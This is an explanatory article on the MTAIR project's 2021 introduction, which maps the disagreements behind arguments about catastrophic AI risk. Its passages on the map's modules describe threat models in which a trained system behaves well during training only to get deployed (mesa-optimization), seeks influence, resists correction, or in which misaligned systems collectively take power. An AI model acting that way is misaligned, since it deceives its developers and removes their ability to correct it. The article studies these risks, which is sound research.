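# The 2021 introduction to the Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project

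## Who wrote the post and what problem it addressed

David Manheim and Aryeh Englander published "Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project: Introduction" on 16 August 2021 on LessWrong, a site where people had argued about AI risk for more than a decade, and on the AI Alignment Forum, its sister site for more technical research. The post introduced a project to map the disagreements behind arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and eventually to add probabilities to the map.

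The introduction was also the first post in a series. Manheim, who posts as Davidmanheim, wrote an index page for the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), which is dated 28 July 2021, nineteen days before the introduction was posted. He wrote there that the team mainly wanted to update the community on its progress. The team also wanted criticism, which it planned to treat as a form of elicitation, the structured questioning of experts.

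### The team and its money

Englander works on applied mathematics and AI at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), and his doctoral research at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County concerns decision and risk analysis under extreme uncertainty. Manheim has a doctorate in public policy from the Pardee RAND Graduate School and analyzes catastrophic risks. Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford led the project with them. He did not sign the introduction, but he was responsible for fitting the separately built parts of the map together.

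The project began as "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", which APL funded for one year. Seven APL staff, including Englander, took part, along with nine volunteers from outside the laboratory. After that year, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, supported the outside members except Eth, whose time was paid for by the Future of Humanity Institute. Englander continued under a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy.

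By August 2021, three funders were supporting different people's work on the project. In a comment on a later instalment, Englander wrote that the team could certainly use more money or interns, because quite a few areas had not received enough attention while everyone was busy with other parts.

### Transformative AI and high-level machine intelligence

A common definition of transformative AI is AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Manheim and Englander did not define the term in the introduction, but Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose earlier work the project builds on, gave this definition when he summarised a forecasting report.

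Most of the map concerns a slightly different concept, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which describes AI by what it can do. In the instalment on paths to HLMI, the team defined it as machines that can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can learn to perform them quickly by human standards. The machines can do this individually or collectively, so a large collection of specialised systems would count as well as a single general one. HLMI would still need very broad abilities, because managers, scientists and company founders process information for a living, and their work involves messy physical and social situations.

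The team chose the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) over "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" because many people think those phrases carry assumptions about the nature of intelligence that not everyone accepts. It avoided "transformative AI" for the same reason, despite the project's name. In a footnote to the introduction, Manheim and Englander described HLMI as a precursor to transformative AI and a likely cause of it. But either can exist without the other. A narrower technology might transform an economy without being able to do a manager's job, and HLMI might exist for some time before it changed very much.

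### A debate that is hard to follow

Manheim and Englander complained that many books, articles and blog posts give reasons to expect a catastrophe from AI, but that these reasons differ in both their details and their central ideas. Critics then dispute different assumptions. Two people can therefore agree that AI is dangerous while sharing few premises, and a good rebuttal of one person's argument may not apply to the other's.

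The exchanges also become long and full of counter-arguments, sub-arguments, unstated assumptions and references to other debates. Many of the debates affect each other in ways that are easy to miss, so someone who reads a whole thread may not notice that its outcome depends on a question being argued elsewhere.

The team calls such a question a crux, meaning that a person who changed their answer to it would also change their conclusion. The project's later summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes cruxes more loosely as "crucial disagreements". Under the stricter definition, a question can be a crux for one reader and a side issue for another. Manheim and Englander allowed for this by asking readers to report missing cruxes, and also to point out items on the map that seemed obvious or irrelevant, since somebody else might disagree. In April 2024,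 Englander again asked LessWrong readers to list their cruxes about existential risk from AI.

### The 2019 diagram

The project built on an earlier map of this kind, which Cottier and Shah (2019) presented in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, posted on LessWrong on 15 August 2019, two years and a day before the MTAIR introduction. Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to a short notice the centre published twelve days later, *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). Ben Cottier later joined the MTAIR team, while Shah gave it feedback from outside.

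Their subject was alignment, which they took to mean getting an AI system to reliably do, or at least try to do, what its overseer intends. They thought people had written plenty of arguments for AI risk but rather little on why anyone should favour one over another, and they meant the diagram to help with that. Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses, phrased as questions. Arrows marked Yes, No or Defer lead from them to other hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches. An accompanying text discusses fifteen hypotheses in turn, most with a reading list and the authors' comments.

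One of the most connected boxes concerns whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be best understood as a single agent pursuing goals without bound. The main alternative is "comprehensive AI services", in which superhuman ability comes from many specialised systems. Cottier and Shah reported that the agent view fits some classical AI theory, but that current AI development and the history of engineering give reasons to expect something else. Some people accept that services may well come first but still expect an incentive to build agents. Others think agency is too vague a concept to argue over yet, a position shown by the Defer arrow. A researcher who expects a goal-directed agent has more reason to demand something close to a proof of safety before anyone switches the system on.

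Two other boxes cover discontinuity, meaning sudden and explosive growth in what AI can do, either on the way to AGI or after it. The authors thought the most likely source before AGI was a new algorithm, a new architecture or a jump in scale, and the most likely source after AGI was a system that improves itself. Either kind of discontinuity leaves people less opportunity to correct course.

Another box concerns corrigibility. A corrigible system here is one that tries to help its overseer and keeps improving its understanding of what the overseer wants. The hypothesis is that such systems sit in a "broad basin", so a system that starts slightly misaligned tends to drift back towards alignment, and only a large error pushes it out of the basin.

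The corrigibility box illustrates the hidden links that Manheim and Englander later complained about. Cottier and Shah noted that people who favour corrigibility disagree over how much theory they need first. Their views range from running experiments with tight feedback and fixing mistakes as they appear to needing a new mathematical theory of preferences. The experimental approach depends on having plenty of chances for trial and error, and therefore on no discontinuity cutting the trials short. Two researchers could therefore argue about corrigibility for a long time when their real disagreement is over how fast AI will improve.

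Cottier and Shah acknowledged that *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* does not break arguments down completely and omits premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the complexity of human values. It covers a part of the field that interested them, and they said they had worked out their selection criteria only in hindsight. An idea had to be closely connected to the problem of AI systems optimising against humans, and it had to have been explained well enough for them to find it plausible. They also warned readers not to follow the arrows blindly, because an arrow stands for a flow of evidence or a loose relation, not a logical implication.

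### What readers found missing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, included the diagram among the news and links in its *September 2019 Newsletter*. In the comments under the post, readers mostly liked the format, and several asked for more of it, but they also had complaints.

One reader observed that the hypotheses all concerned accidents, and that the diagram left out people misusing AI and AI raising other dangers such as nuclear war. The reader thought this choice was defensible but that the authors should have stated it more plainly. The reader also wanted the diagram to cover non-technical questions, especially whether AI researchers will be careful and competent by default, which affects the risk of accidents too. The authors conceded that this was "a real crux". They were more doubtful about covering misuse, because the literature seemed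 too small to map and somebody might first have to set out the best arguments.

Another comment concerned timelines, meaning when AGI will arrive. The diagram included these only indirectly, through the boxes on discontinuity and on whether current methods scale. Yet someone who expects AGI soon may well prefer safety work on today's machine learning to foundational theory that would take too long. The reply was that the authors had never tried to cover timelines fully, and that other people were preparing detailed work on timelines, discontinuity, paths to AGI and the nature of intelligence.

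Readers also complained about individual arrows. One asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to humans being economically outcompeted. The author who answered had not written down the reason in detail and, a few months later, was no longer certain of it. He tried to reconstruct it, and explained that he had left out the arrow the reader expected because the connection seemed too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In October 2021, a later commenter noted that no arrow led from the hypothesis that machine learning scales to AGI to the scenario of many powerful AIs, and that none led from AI services to correcting course through feedback, although better tools ought to make that easier.

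MTAIR addressed only some of these gaps. It covered timelines most fully, with parts of the map on hardware, the requirements for HLMI and when HLMI will arrive. The topics in that reply about forthcoming work closely match the early instalments that Davidmanheim lists, on the nature of intelligence, paths to HLMI and takeoff. MTAIR covered non-technical factors only partly. A race to build HLMI is one of the map's inputs, and the plan included governance proposals as well as technical ones, but the overview in the introduction lists no separate part on whether researchers will be careful. The project largely left out misuse. The map's two main outcomes are catastrophically misaligned HLMI and a more gradual loss of control, both of which involve AI that people fail to align or control.

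The problem of forgotten reasons came partly from a lack of suitable software. Cottier and Shah had put their comments in a separate text because they had no tool that would embed them neatly in the diagram. In the MTAIR map, users could hover over a box to read the relevant paragraph, although Englander acknowledged during the series that the team had not yet filled in all the descriptions.

The largest change was the plan to use numbers, an idea at least one reader had reached independently. That reader had started to rebuild the 2019 diagram in belief-network software, intending to assign probabilities and use the calculated results to decide what to believe, but stopped in October 2021 to ask whether a newer version existed. The MTAIR introduction had been online for about two months by then.

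## How the map represents a disagreement

In the 2019 diagram, an arrow could represent a flow of evidence or only a loose relation. The MTAIR team wanted to calculate with its map, so it made every arrow from A to B mean that information about A changes the probability of B.

### Boxes and arrows

The team drew the map in Analytica, a commercial modelling program. Its basic unit is the node, a box that represents one hypothesis, crux or quantity, such as whether HLMI will be agentive (pursue goals as an agent does) or how quickly computing gets cheaper. A module is a box with a bold outline that contains a smaller map. Most boxes in the top-level diagram are modules, so a reader can follow the whole argument before opening its parts.

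Small square boxes stand for AND, OR and NOT. For example, HLMI might arrive by several technical routes, and the team took its arrival date to be the earliest date on which any route succeeds, which is an OR. Each route needs both enough computing power and suitable software, which is an AND. These boxes can distort an estimate when the dates fed into them contain independent errors. The earliest date among several routes will tend to be too early, and the latest date among several requirements will tend to be too late. The team noted both biases, could not tell which was larger, and corrected for neither.

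An arrow can represent an inference as well as a causal effect. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the instalment on how AI might advance around and after the arrival of HLMI, Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth gave the example of an arrow from the date of HLMI to the number of fundamental breakthroughs that researchers still have to make. The number of missing breakthroughs affects the date, but the arrow runs the other way because somebody who learned that HLMI was only a few years away could infer that few breakthroughs remained.

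The arrows cannot form a loop. If A depended on B and B depended on A, the program would need each probability before it could calculate the other. The team therefore had to choose one direction for the arrow between the date and the breakthroughs, although evidence about either is also evidence about the other. The rule also makes it hard to represent feedback in the real world. Early AI might enlarge the economy that pays for further AI, and spending on chips might change their price, which would change the spending again. The team acknowledged that its model captured neither effect. The model could include a feedback process only if the whole process was inside one box, as with the question of whether AI that improves AI will set off explosive growth.

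Some of the published diagrams contain double-headed arrows between modules. Analytica draws these when a module contains an alias, a linked copy of a node that belongs to another module. The influence runs in one direction, even though the arrows look like loops.

### From hardware to catastrophe

The top-level diagram starts with five inputs: neuroscience, hardware, AI progress and the requirements for HLMI, a possible race to build it, and a module of analogies and general assumptions about intelligence. These feed the part of the map that estimates when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be. For instance, the team estimated the computing power available to an HLMI project by dividing the project's likely budget by the price of computing. A race changes the budget, and the team assumed that a government starting a large project would spend about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in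 line with the Apollo and Manhattan programmes.

The analogies module concerns how hard it will be to improve an AI that is already at about the human level. People base their arguments on human evolution, the brain, the history of culture and the record of AI itself. For example, some argue that the human neocortex has a uniform structure, which suggests that intelligence comes from a simple algorithm and that AI will be easy to improve. Two people can agree about the neocortex and still disagree about whether it is relevant to machines.

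The team separated these two disagreements with a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim, a user estimates how probable it would be if improvements were easy and if they were hard. The further apart the estimates are, the more the claim shifts the conclusion, and if they are equal it has no effect. The method treats the claims as independent of one another once the difficulty of improvement is fixed, which is a strong assumption because they all concern intelligence.

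The results feed into the part of the map about takeoff, which Martin and Eth split into four questions. They filled in the answers they understood three writers to have given in public: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; and Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on the subject at length. They also added a sceptic for comparison.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
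|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will ability jump suddenly around HLMI, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow once HLMI matures? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, after complete doublings of about a year | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
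| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about whether a sudden jump will come with HLMI and whether power will end up in a few systems. Christiano and Hanson disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but both expect many comparable systems. An argument about "fast takeoff" could concern any row of this table, and the participants may not realize which.

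Another module covers mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Such a system might behave well during training only so that people will deploy it. In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, Eth and Martin connected this possibility to several other parts of the map. It makes HLMI less likely to be corrigible, more likely to seek influence over people, and harder to catch behaving badly.

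These effects make it more likely that people end up with misaligned HLMI. On the map, this happens only if HLMI arrives and people fail both to align it beforehand and to correct it afterwards.

Aligning HLMI beforehand means getting it right on the first try, for instance by having it learn human values accurately. Correcting it later depends on whether it is corrigible, whether people notice when it misbehaves, and how much time they have. Early HLMI might also help if it advances safety research faster than it advances its own abilities. A fast takeoff is a much bigger problem for correcting HLMI later than for aligning it beforehand, because an HLMI that is already aligned needs no correction. A person's view of takeoff speed can therefore affect which safety research they think is worth funding.

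The two main outputs are on the far side of the diagram. One of them, catastrophically misaligned HLMI, requires a single project or coalition to have aims that would lead it to cause an existential catastrophe and to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power over the rest of the world to neutralise any opposition. These aims can belong to the AI or to the people directing it, so the map has one narrow branch for misuse.

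Loss of control covers cases in which nobody gains such an advantage, and the map includes three versions. In the first, many AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want until civilisation can no longer recover. In the second, misaligned systems seek influence and collectively take power. In the third, AI does what its users ask, but competition between those users destroys most of what they value. The third version doesn't require a technical failure of alignment, so someone who thinks alignment is easy could still assign loss of control a high probability.

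### A worked example

Manheim and Englander illustrated the map with a short chain. Whether HLMI is agentive affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it can do so affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe. They gave no figures, so the numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose the probability that HLMI is agentive is 0.6. The probability of self-improvement is 0.5 if it is agentive and 0.1 if it is not. A fast takeoff has a probability of 0.4 with self-improvement and 0.05 without it. Catastrophe has a probability of 0.3 after a fast takeoff and 0.1 after a slow one. At each step, the calculation weights the two possibilities by how likely they are:

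- Self-improvement: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34
- Fast takeoff: 0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.169
- Catastrophe: 0.169 × 0.3 + 0.831 × 0.1 = 0.134, or 13.4%

Suppose a critic thinks agentive HLMI is unlikely and lowers the first number from 0.6 to 0.2. The final figure falls only to 12.3%. A second critic accepts the 0.6 but thinks people would cope well with a slow takeoff, and lowers the probability of catastrophe in that case from 0.1 to 0.02. The final figure then falls to 6.7%, half its original value.

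The first change has little effect because its influence shrinks at each step. Being agentive raises the chance of self-improvement by 0.4, self-improvement raises the chance of a fast takeoff by 0.35, and a fast takeoff raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.2. The product is 0.028, so even moving from certainty that HLMI will not be agentive to certainty that it will be would add only 2.8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. On these numbers, two people who want to settle their disagreement about catastrophe would do better to discuss slow takeoffs than agency.

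### When people dispute the arrows

Manheim and Englander titled one part of the introduction "The Model is (Already) Wrong". They expected readers to disagree with them and with each other, and they knew that many items in the overview were contentious or unclear. They also wrote that both the values and the connections between the nodes were open to dispute.

A dispute about a value is easy to handle because a user can type in a different number, but a dispute about a connection is harder. In the example above, agency affects catastrophe only through takeoff speed. Someone might object that an agentive system is dangerous at any takeoff speed because it has reasons to gather influence. The full map does contain such a route, since Cottier, Eth and Martin made influence-seeking depend partly on whether HLMI is agent-like.

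Adding a direct arrow from agency to catastrophe requires four probabilities of catastrophe instead of two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agentive HLMI leads to catastrophe with a probability of 0.4 after a fast takeoff and 0.15 after a slow one, and that the probabilities for non-agentive HLMI are 0.1 and 0.02. If everything else stays the same, the overall probability of catastrophe is again 13.4%. But lowering the probability of agentive HLMI to 0.2 now reduces it to 6.3%, whereas the same change barely affected it before. Two people could therefore agree on every box and on the final figure but disagree about which question matters most.

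Some structural assumptions are also hard for a user to see. Cottier, Eth and Martin acknowledged that their logic was more binary than they thought justified. They had ignored the possibility that people might recover from a temporary loss of control, or that some systems might be aligned and others misaligned. A reader who believes recovery is likely would have to add a box to the map, because it has no number for that belief that they could change.

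The problem extends beyond MTAIR. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject's technical foundations, describes both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of the main parameters as contested. It also discusses fault trees, which use AND and OR gates to calculate the probability of a failure and to find the combinations of events that would produce it. That calculation depends on having the right gates.

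### Whether finding the cruxes helps

One hope for mapping cruxes is that it will help people see what they disagree about. Another is that seeing this will bring them closer together. Two later studies are relevant to these hopes, although neither tested MTAIR's map.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together on the question that divides them, in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues announced the findings in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. FRI recruited two groups of eleven people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and two domain experts. The concerned group were domain experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the wider effective altruism community.

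Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI asked them to look for cruxes, which it defined more narrowly than MTAIR did. A crux was a question, usually one that would be settled by 2030, whose answer was expected to change a group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as much as possible.

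The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. By FRI's measure, learning the answer to one of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out that a low figure is partly to be expected, because if one near-term question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

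Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the result, because FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One commenter was less satisfied, noting that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments did not mention that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which was the first point in the concerned group's own summary.

The project did make the disagreement clearer. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed enormously over when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were a weak crux. The best questions for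 each group also tended to differ, so an answer that changed one group's views might have little effect on the other's.

For MTAIR, this supports the hope that mapping a disagreement will clarify it, but counts against the hope that it will lead to agreement, at least over eight weeks and with so few people. The sceptics also tended to distrust forecasts based on theoretical arguments with several steps, which is awkward for MTAIR because its map consists largely of such arguments. A sceptic might have no objection to any particular box or arrow and still not believe the number the map produces. The team did include some estimates based on historical trends and past technologies, which such a person might find more persuasive. FRI also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, and the top-level diagram has no box for that.

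Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away with a more detailed understanding of the problem. In a survey of scholars who had taken part, reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

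The other study, *Why They Disagree* by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), used language models to analyse what guests had said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. Many of the guests were AI researchers and executives, and they mostly never argued with each other. The study first appeared online in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

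Two models separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. This gave 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these, the models judged that one person could not hold both conclusions.

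For conflicting pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and value judgements 11.1%. The figure for current facts was about half of what their share of the premises would predict.

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven points of conflict and traced them to three underlying disagreements: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large population of good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following new technologies applies when there is no second chance. The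 first two correspond closely to MTAIR's boxes on takeoff, distributed HLMI and correcting course later, which is modest evidence that the team chose sensible boxes.

The findings need some caution. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this tested whether the models reported arguments faithfully, not whether they classified disagreements correctly. Koçak and colleagues also analysed only public statements, which may differ from the reasoning that led people to their views. They did not test whether seeing the results would change anyone's mind, and they offered the method mainly to help observers.

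Even so, the large share of causal disputes matters for a project like MTAIR. A forecast usually belongs in a box, where a user can replace one number with another. A claim that one thing leads to another will often appear on the map as an arrow, which is harder for a user to change. If podcast guests are representative, causal claims are the most common root of disagreement about existential risk.

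## The promised posts and how readers responded

Manheim and Englander wrote that the rest of the series would appear "over the coming weeks". They promised the instalment on analogies later the same week and the one on paths to HLMI after it, and they reserved the last post for their plans to put numbers into the map. The analogies instalment came out four days after the introduction, but the series took much longer than a few weeks. The seventh part appeared sixteen weeks after the first. Davidmanheim lists eight parts on the index page:

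1. *Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project: Introduction*, by David Manheim and Aryeh Englander (16 August 2021): the aims of the project and an overview of the map.
2. *Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence*, by Issa Rice and Sammy Martin (20 August 2021): what evolution, the brain, human history and earlier AI suggest about how hard AI will be to improve.
3. *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, by Daniel Eth (between 20 August and 30 September 2021): when HLMI will arrive and by which technical route.
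4. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, by Martin and Eth (30 September 2021): how AI and the economy might change around and after the arrival of HLMI.
5. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*, by Ben Cottier (12 October 2021): the risks from mesa-optimization.
6. *Modeling the impact of safety agendas*, by Cottier (5 November 2021): how research programmes might prevent misaligned HLMI.
7. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, by Cottier, Eth and Martin (6 December 2021): the ways in which HLMI could lead to catastrophe.
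8. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Manheim (after 6 December 2021): how to question experts about all this.

The team therefore wrote about every subject the introduction had left for later posts, though some parts were much less finished than others. Cottier warned that the part on safety agendas was more of a work in progress than the rest. He covered "three (or perhaps two and a half)" approaches, the half being transparency, or research into what goes on inside AI systems. In his model, each agenda had its own path to success, which did not suit transparency because it can support several other agendas at once. The team never wrote a separate post on a possible race to build HLMI, although such a race affects several modules.

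In the last post, the team only partly kept its promise about numbers, dealing mainly with how to question experts and much less with calculation. In June 2022 it explained the model again in a single document, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*.

### Votes and comments

By December 2025 the introduction had 35 points on the Alignment Forum, the highest score in the series, and no comments. The other parts had between 17 and 28 points. The part on analogies had eleven comments, the one on paths to HLMI had eight, the one on safety agendas had six, and the one on takeoff had one. The parts on mesa-optimization, failure modes and elicitation had no comments.

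LessWrong can have comments that the Alignment Forum does not show. There are a few of these under the elicitation post but none under the introduction. Scores were also higher on LessWrong. On its topic page *AI Takeoff* in March 2025, the analogies instalment had 57 points and twelve comments, and the takeoff instalment had 63 points and still only one comment. The instalments on mesa-optimization, safety agendas and failure modes had 45, 51 and 54 points respectively.

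The lack of comments under the introduction doesn't show whether readers agreed with it. Manheim and Englander had said in it that they mainly wanted feedback on the detailed parts still to come. At least five people, including Shah, had also given feedback on the posts before publication, so some criticism that might have appeared in public had probably already reached the team.

One reader of the instalment on paths to HLMI thought people were underrating the series. They suggested that it struggled to hold attention because it was very long and dense, and mostly summarised existing arguments instead of defending a controversial claim. The scores on *AI Takeoff* fit that guess. In November 2021, less than two months after the team posted its map of the takeoff debate, LessWrong published a conversation in which Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the same subject. It had 208 points and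 176 comments by March 2025. Both men were well known and they openly disagreed, which probably explains much of the difference in response, but readers were evidently interested in discussing takeoff that autumn.

Some people used the series without commenting on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, linked to the takeoff instalment in its annual report for 2021. An introductory text on AI safety also linked to that instalment in March 2024.

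### Whether a claim is true and whether it matters

The analogies instalment received the most comments. Rice and Martin included the naive Bayes classifier because it separates a claim's truth from its relevance to HLMI. Specialists can often assess whether, say, intelligence rose quickly during human evolution, but nobody is nearly as sure what that implies about machines.

The classifier works by multiplying odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that AI will be easy to improve at the human level. They accept that the human neocortex has a uniform structure, which they think is 1.5 times as likely if improvement is easy as if it is hard. Their odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If they accept a second claim of the same strength, the odds become 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

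The second claim might be one that Rice and Martin took from Yudkowsky, that the brain's design must be simple because the human genome is small. But a uniform neocortex is also evidence of a simple design. The classifier doesn't account for this overlap, so it can count much of the same evidence twice.

One commenter questioned the genome argument. They agreed that the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but thought the limit could be quite high because much of the information comes from the environment. On the map, this is an objection to the claim's relevance. Someone who agreed with the commenter could accept the size of the genome and still reduce the claim's effect by moving the two probabilities closer together.

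A reader also objected to a box labelled "ML exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" (ML means machine learning), pointing out that people can expect a fast takeoff for two opposite reasons. Some think researchers have already found the key insight, so today's systems will keep improving as they get bigger. Others, including more or less this reader, think the insight is still missing and that today's methods are a dead end, "like getting to the moon by climbing bigger trees". The second group would answer no to the box, and the map would count that answer as evidence against sudden progress, even though they expect the missing insight to cause it.

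A team member mostly agreed and said later posts would go into the details. The team had not named the box after a single big breakthrough because some people instead expect a "missing gear", which could be as minor as a changed setting in the training procedure. The reader then suggested that the label at least specify whether "ML" meant today's algorithms, the algorithms that eventually produce HLMI, or all of them.

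In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth did allow for the reader's view. In their model, AI can jump to HLMI if the last step is a missing gear, or if so few breakthroughs remain that each is a large part of the problem. They provisionally defined "few" as at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and at most nine smaller advances. But the number of remaining breakthroughs in their model depends on how hard improvement is, which the analogies module estimates, so an ambiguous answer to the original box could still distort the result.

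### GPT-3 and the primate brain

Rice and Martin had cited a remark by Yudkowsky about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Someone had got it to write a working web app from a short prompt. Rice and Martin took the remark to mean that machine learning systems become more capable and more general very quickly as computing power grows or algorithms improve slightly.

A reader thought Yudkowsky was making a different point, about whether intelligence comes in separate pieces. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had argued that human-level AI would need a great deal of accumulated content, and called the idea of getting it by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". The reader took Yudkowsky to be saying that one team could write a fairly simple program that would learn many skills by itself, with GPT-3 as his example. The reader added that they had not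 read most of the debate and might be wrong.

The team member who replied agreed that this was Yudkowsky's direct claim. The instalment was meant to spell out the observation behind it, and he filled in the remaining steps. GPT-3 gained its abilities by absorbing data, without anyone building in a module for writing apps. If HLMI works in the same way, it too will start as a relatively small model and gain abilities as it grows, and improvements at that level will be easy. The argument does not require HLMI to resemble GPT-3 in other respects.

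This argument dates from 2021, when it was still surprising for an AI to write a short working app. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That progress makes Hanson's "pure fantasy" look much too strong. It does not by itself establish the last step of the argument, because improvement could still become harder at or beyond the human level.

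The missing crux raised in this thread was whether the human brain is a scaled-up version of an ordinary primate or mammal brain. If it is, evolution may have needed little more than extra size to produce human intelligence. The comment's wording ("we should have included") indicates that the team noticed the omission itself. A reader replied that the idea seemed right for the senses and emotions, but that language and mathematics looked like a large leap because other animals seem to manage little or no recursion (nesting one structure inside another). Eth used the crux in the next instalment and described it as part of the analogies module. Either the team had added it within a few weeks, or it had been in the model all along and was missing only from the post.

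### Objections about the routes to HLMI

The reader who thought the series underrated also wanted an interactive website where people could enter their own numbers and see the conclusions change. Englander replied that the model could already do this and that the team had built "a nice dashboard" for it. The team had not shown the dashboard because the series was about the map, and the dashboard belonged to the project's second phase. He added that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation.

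A longer exchange was about how much computing power it would take to produce HLMI by simulating evolution. Eth's estimate depended partly on the "hard paths hypothesis", the idea that few environments select straightforwardly for general intelligence. One reader suggested that Earth might have produced several other species as intelligent as humans that left no trace because they lacked hands, long childhoods or social lives. If there had been ten intelligent species and only one had built a civilization, the computing power needed to evolve one would be about a tenth of the estimate based on humans alone.

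The team member replied that this was very unlikely. Intelligence and hands skilled enough to make tools each make the other more useful, so such traits should evolve together. Fossil and brain evidence also suggests that the most intelligent birds and mammals have gradually become more intelligent over the past 100 million years, which leaves no obvious period for an earlier peak. Even a few forgotten species would barely change an estimate that is uncertain by many factors of ten. But the team member conceded that Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck, which engineers running a simulation would not need.

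The same reader proposed a route that the map did not list. Developers could record human brain activity, train a neural network to predict it, and then train that network on useful tasks, hoping it had picked up some of the brain's methods. The team member first replied that the box for "other methods" already covered this, which he called a "cop-out answer". He then conceded that the model did not handle approaches that fall between its categories well. This is a more serious problem than a missing box, because the map takes the earliest date on which any route succeeds, and a mixture of two routes might succeed before either would alone.

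Another reader disputed two of Eth's labels. The reader argued that "symbolic" AI, which works with explicit concepts and rules, need not depend on hand-coded knowledge, because a program could learn a large symbolic model from raw data. The reader also disliked "cognitive-science approach", because cognitive scientists mostly study what adult brains do, whereas somebody building HLMI might only need to know how brains learn. The reply accepted the point about symbolic AI and added that a partly hand-built system can still do well as computing gets cheaper, if it uses the extra power well.

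The map includes the year in which Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper computing, ends. One commenter doubted that this was a crux for anyone's forecast, and asked to hear from anyone who would expect AGI by 2035 if the trend continued but by 2050 if it stopped before 2030. The reply was that few people would put it that way, but that some expect computing to improve less than a fifth as fast once the trend ends. If hardware holds back HLMI, those people's forecasts depend heavily on the date, whether or not they have noticed.

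### Takeoff, safety agendas and access to the model

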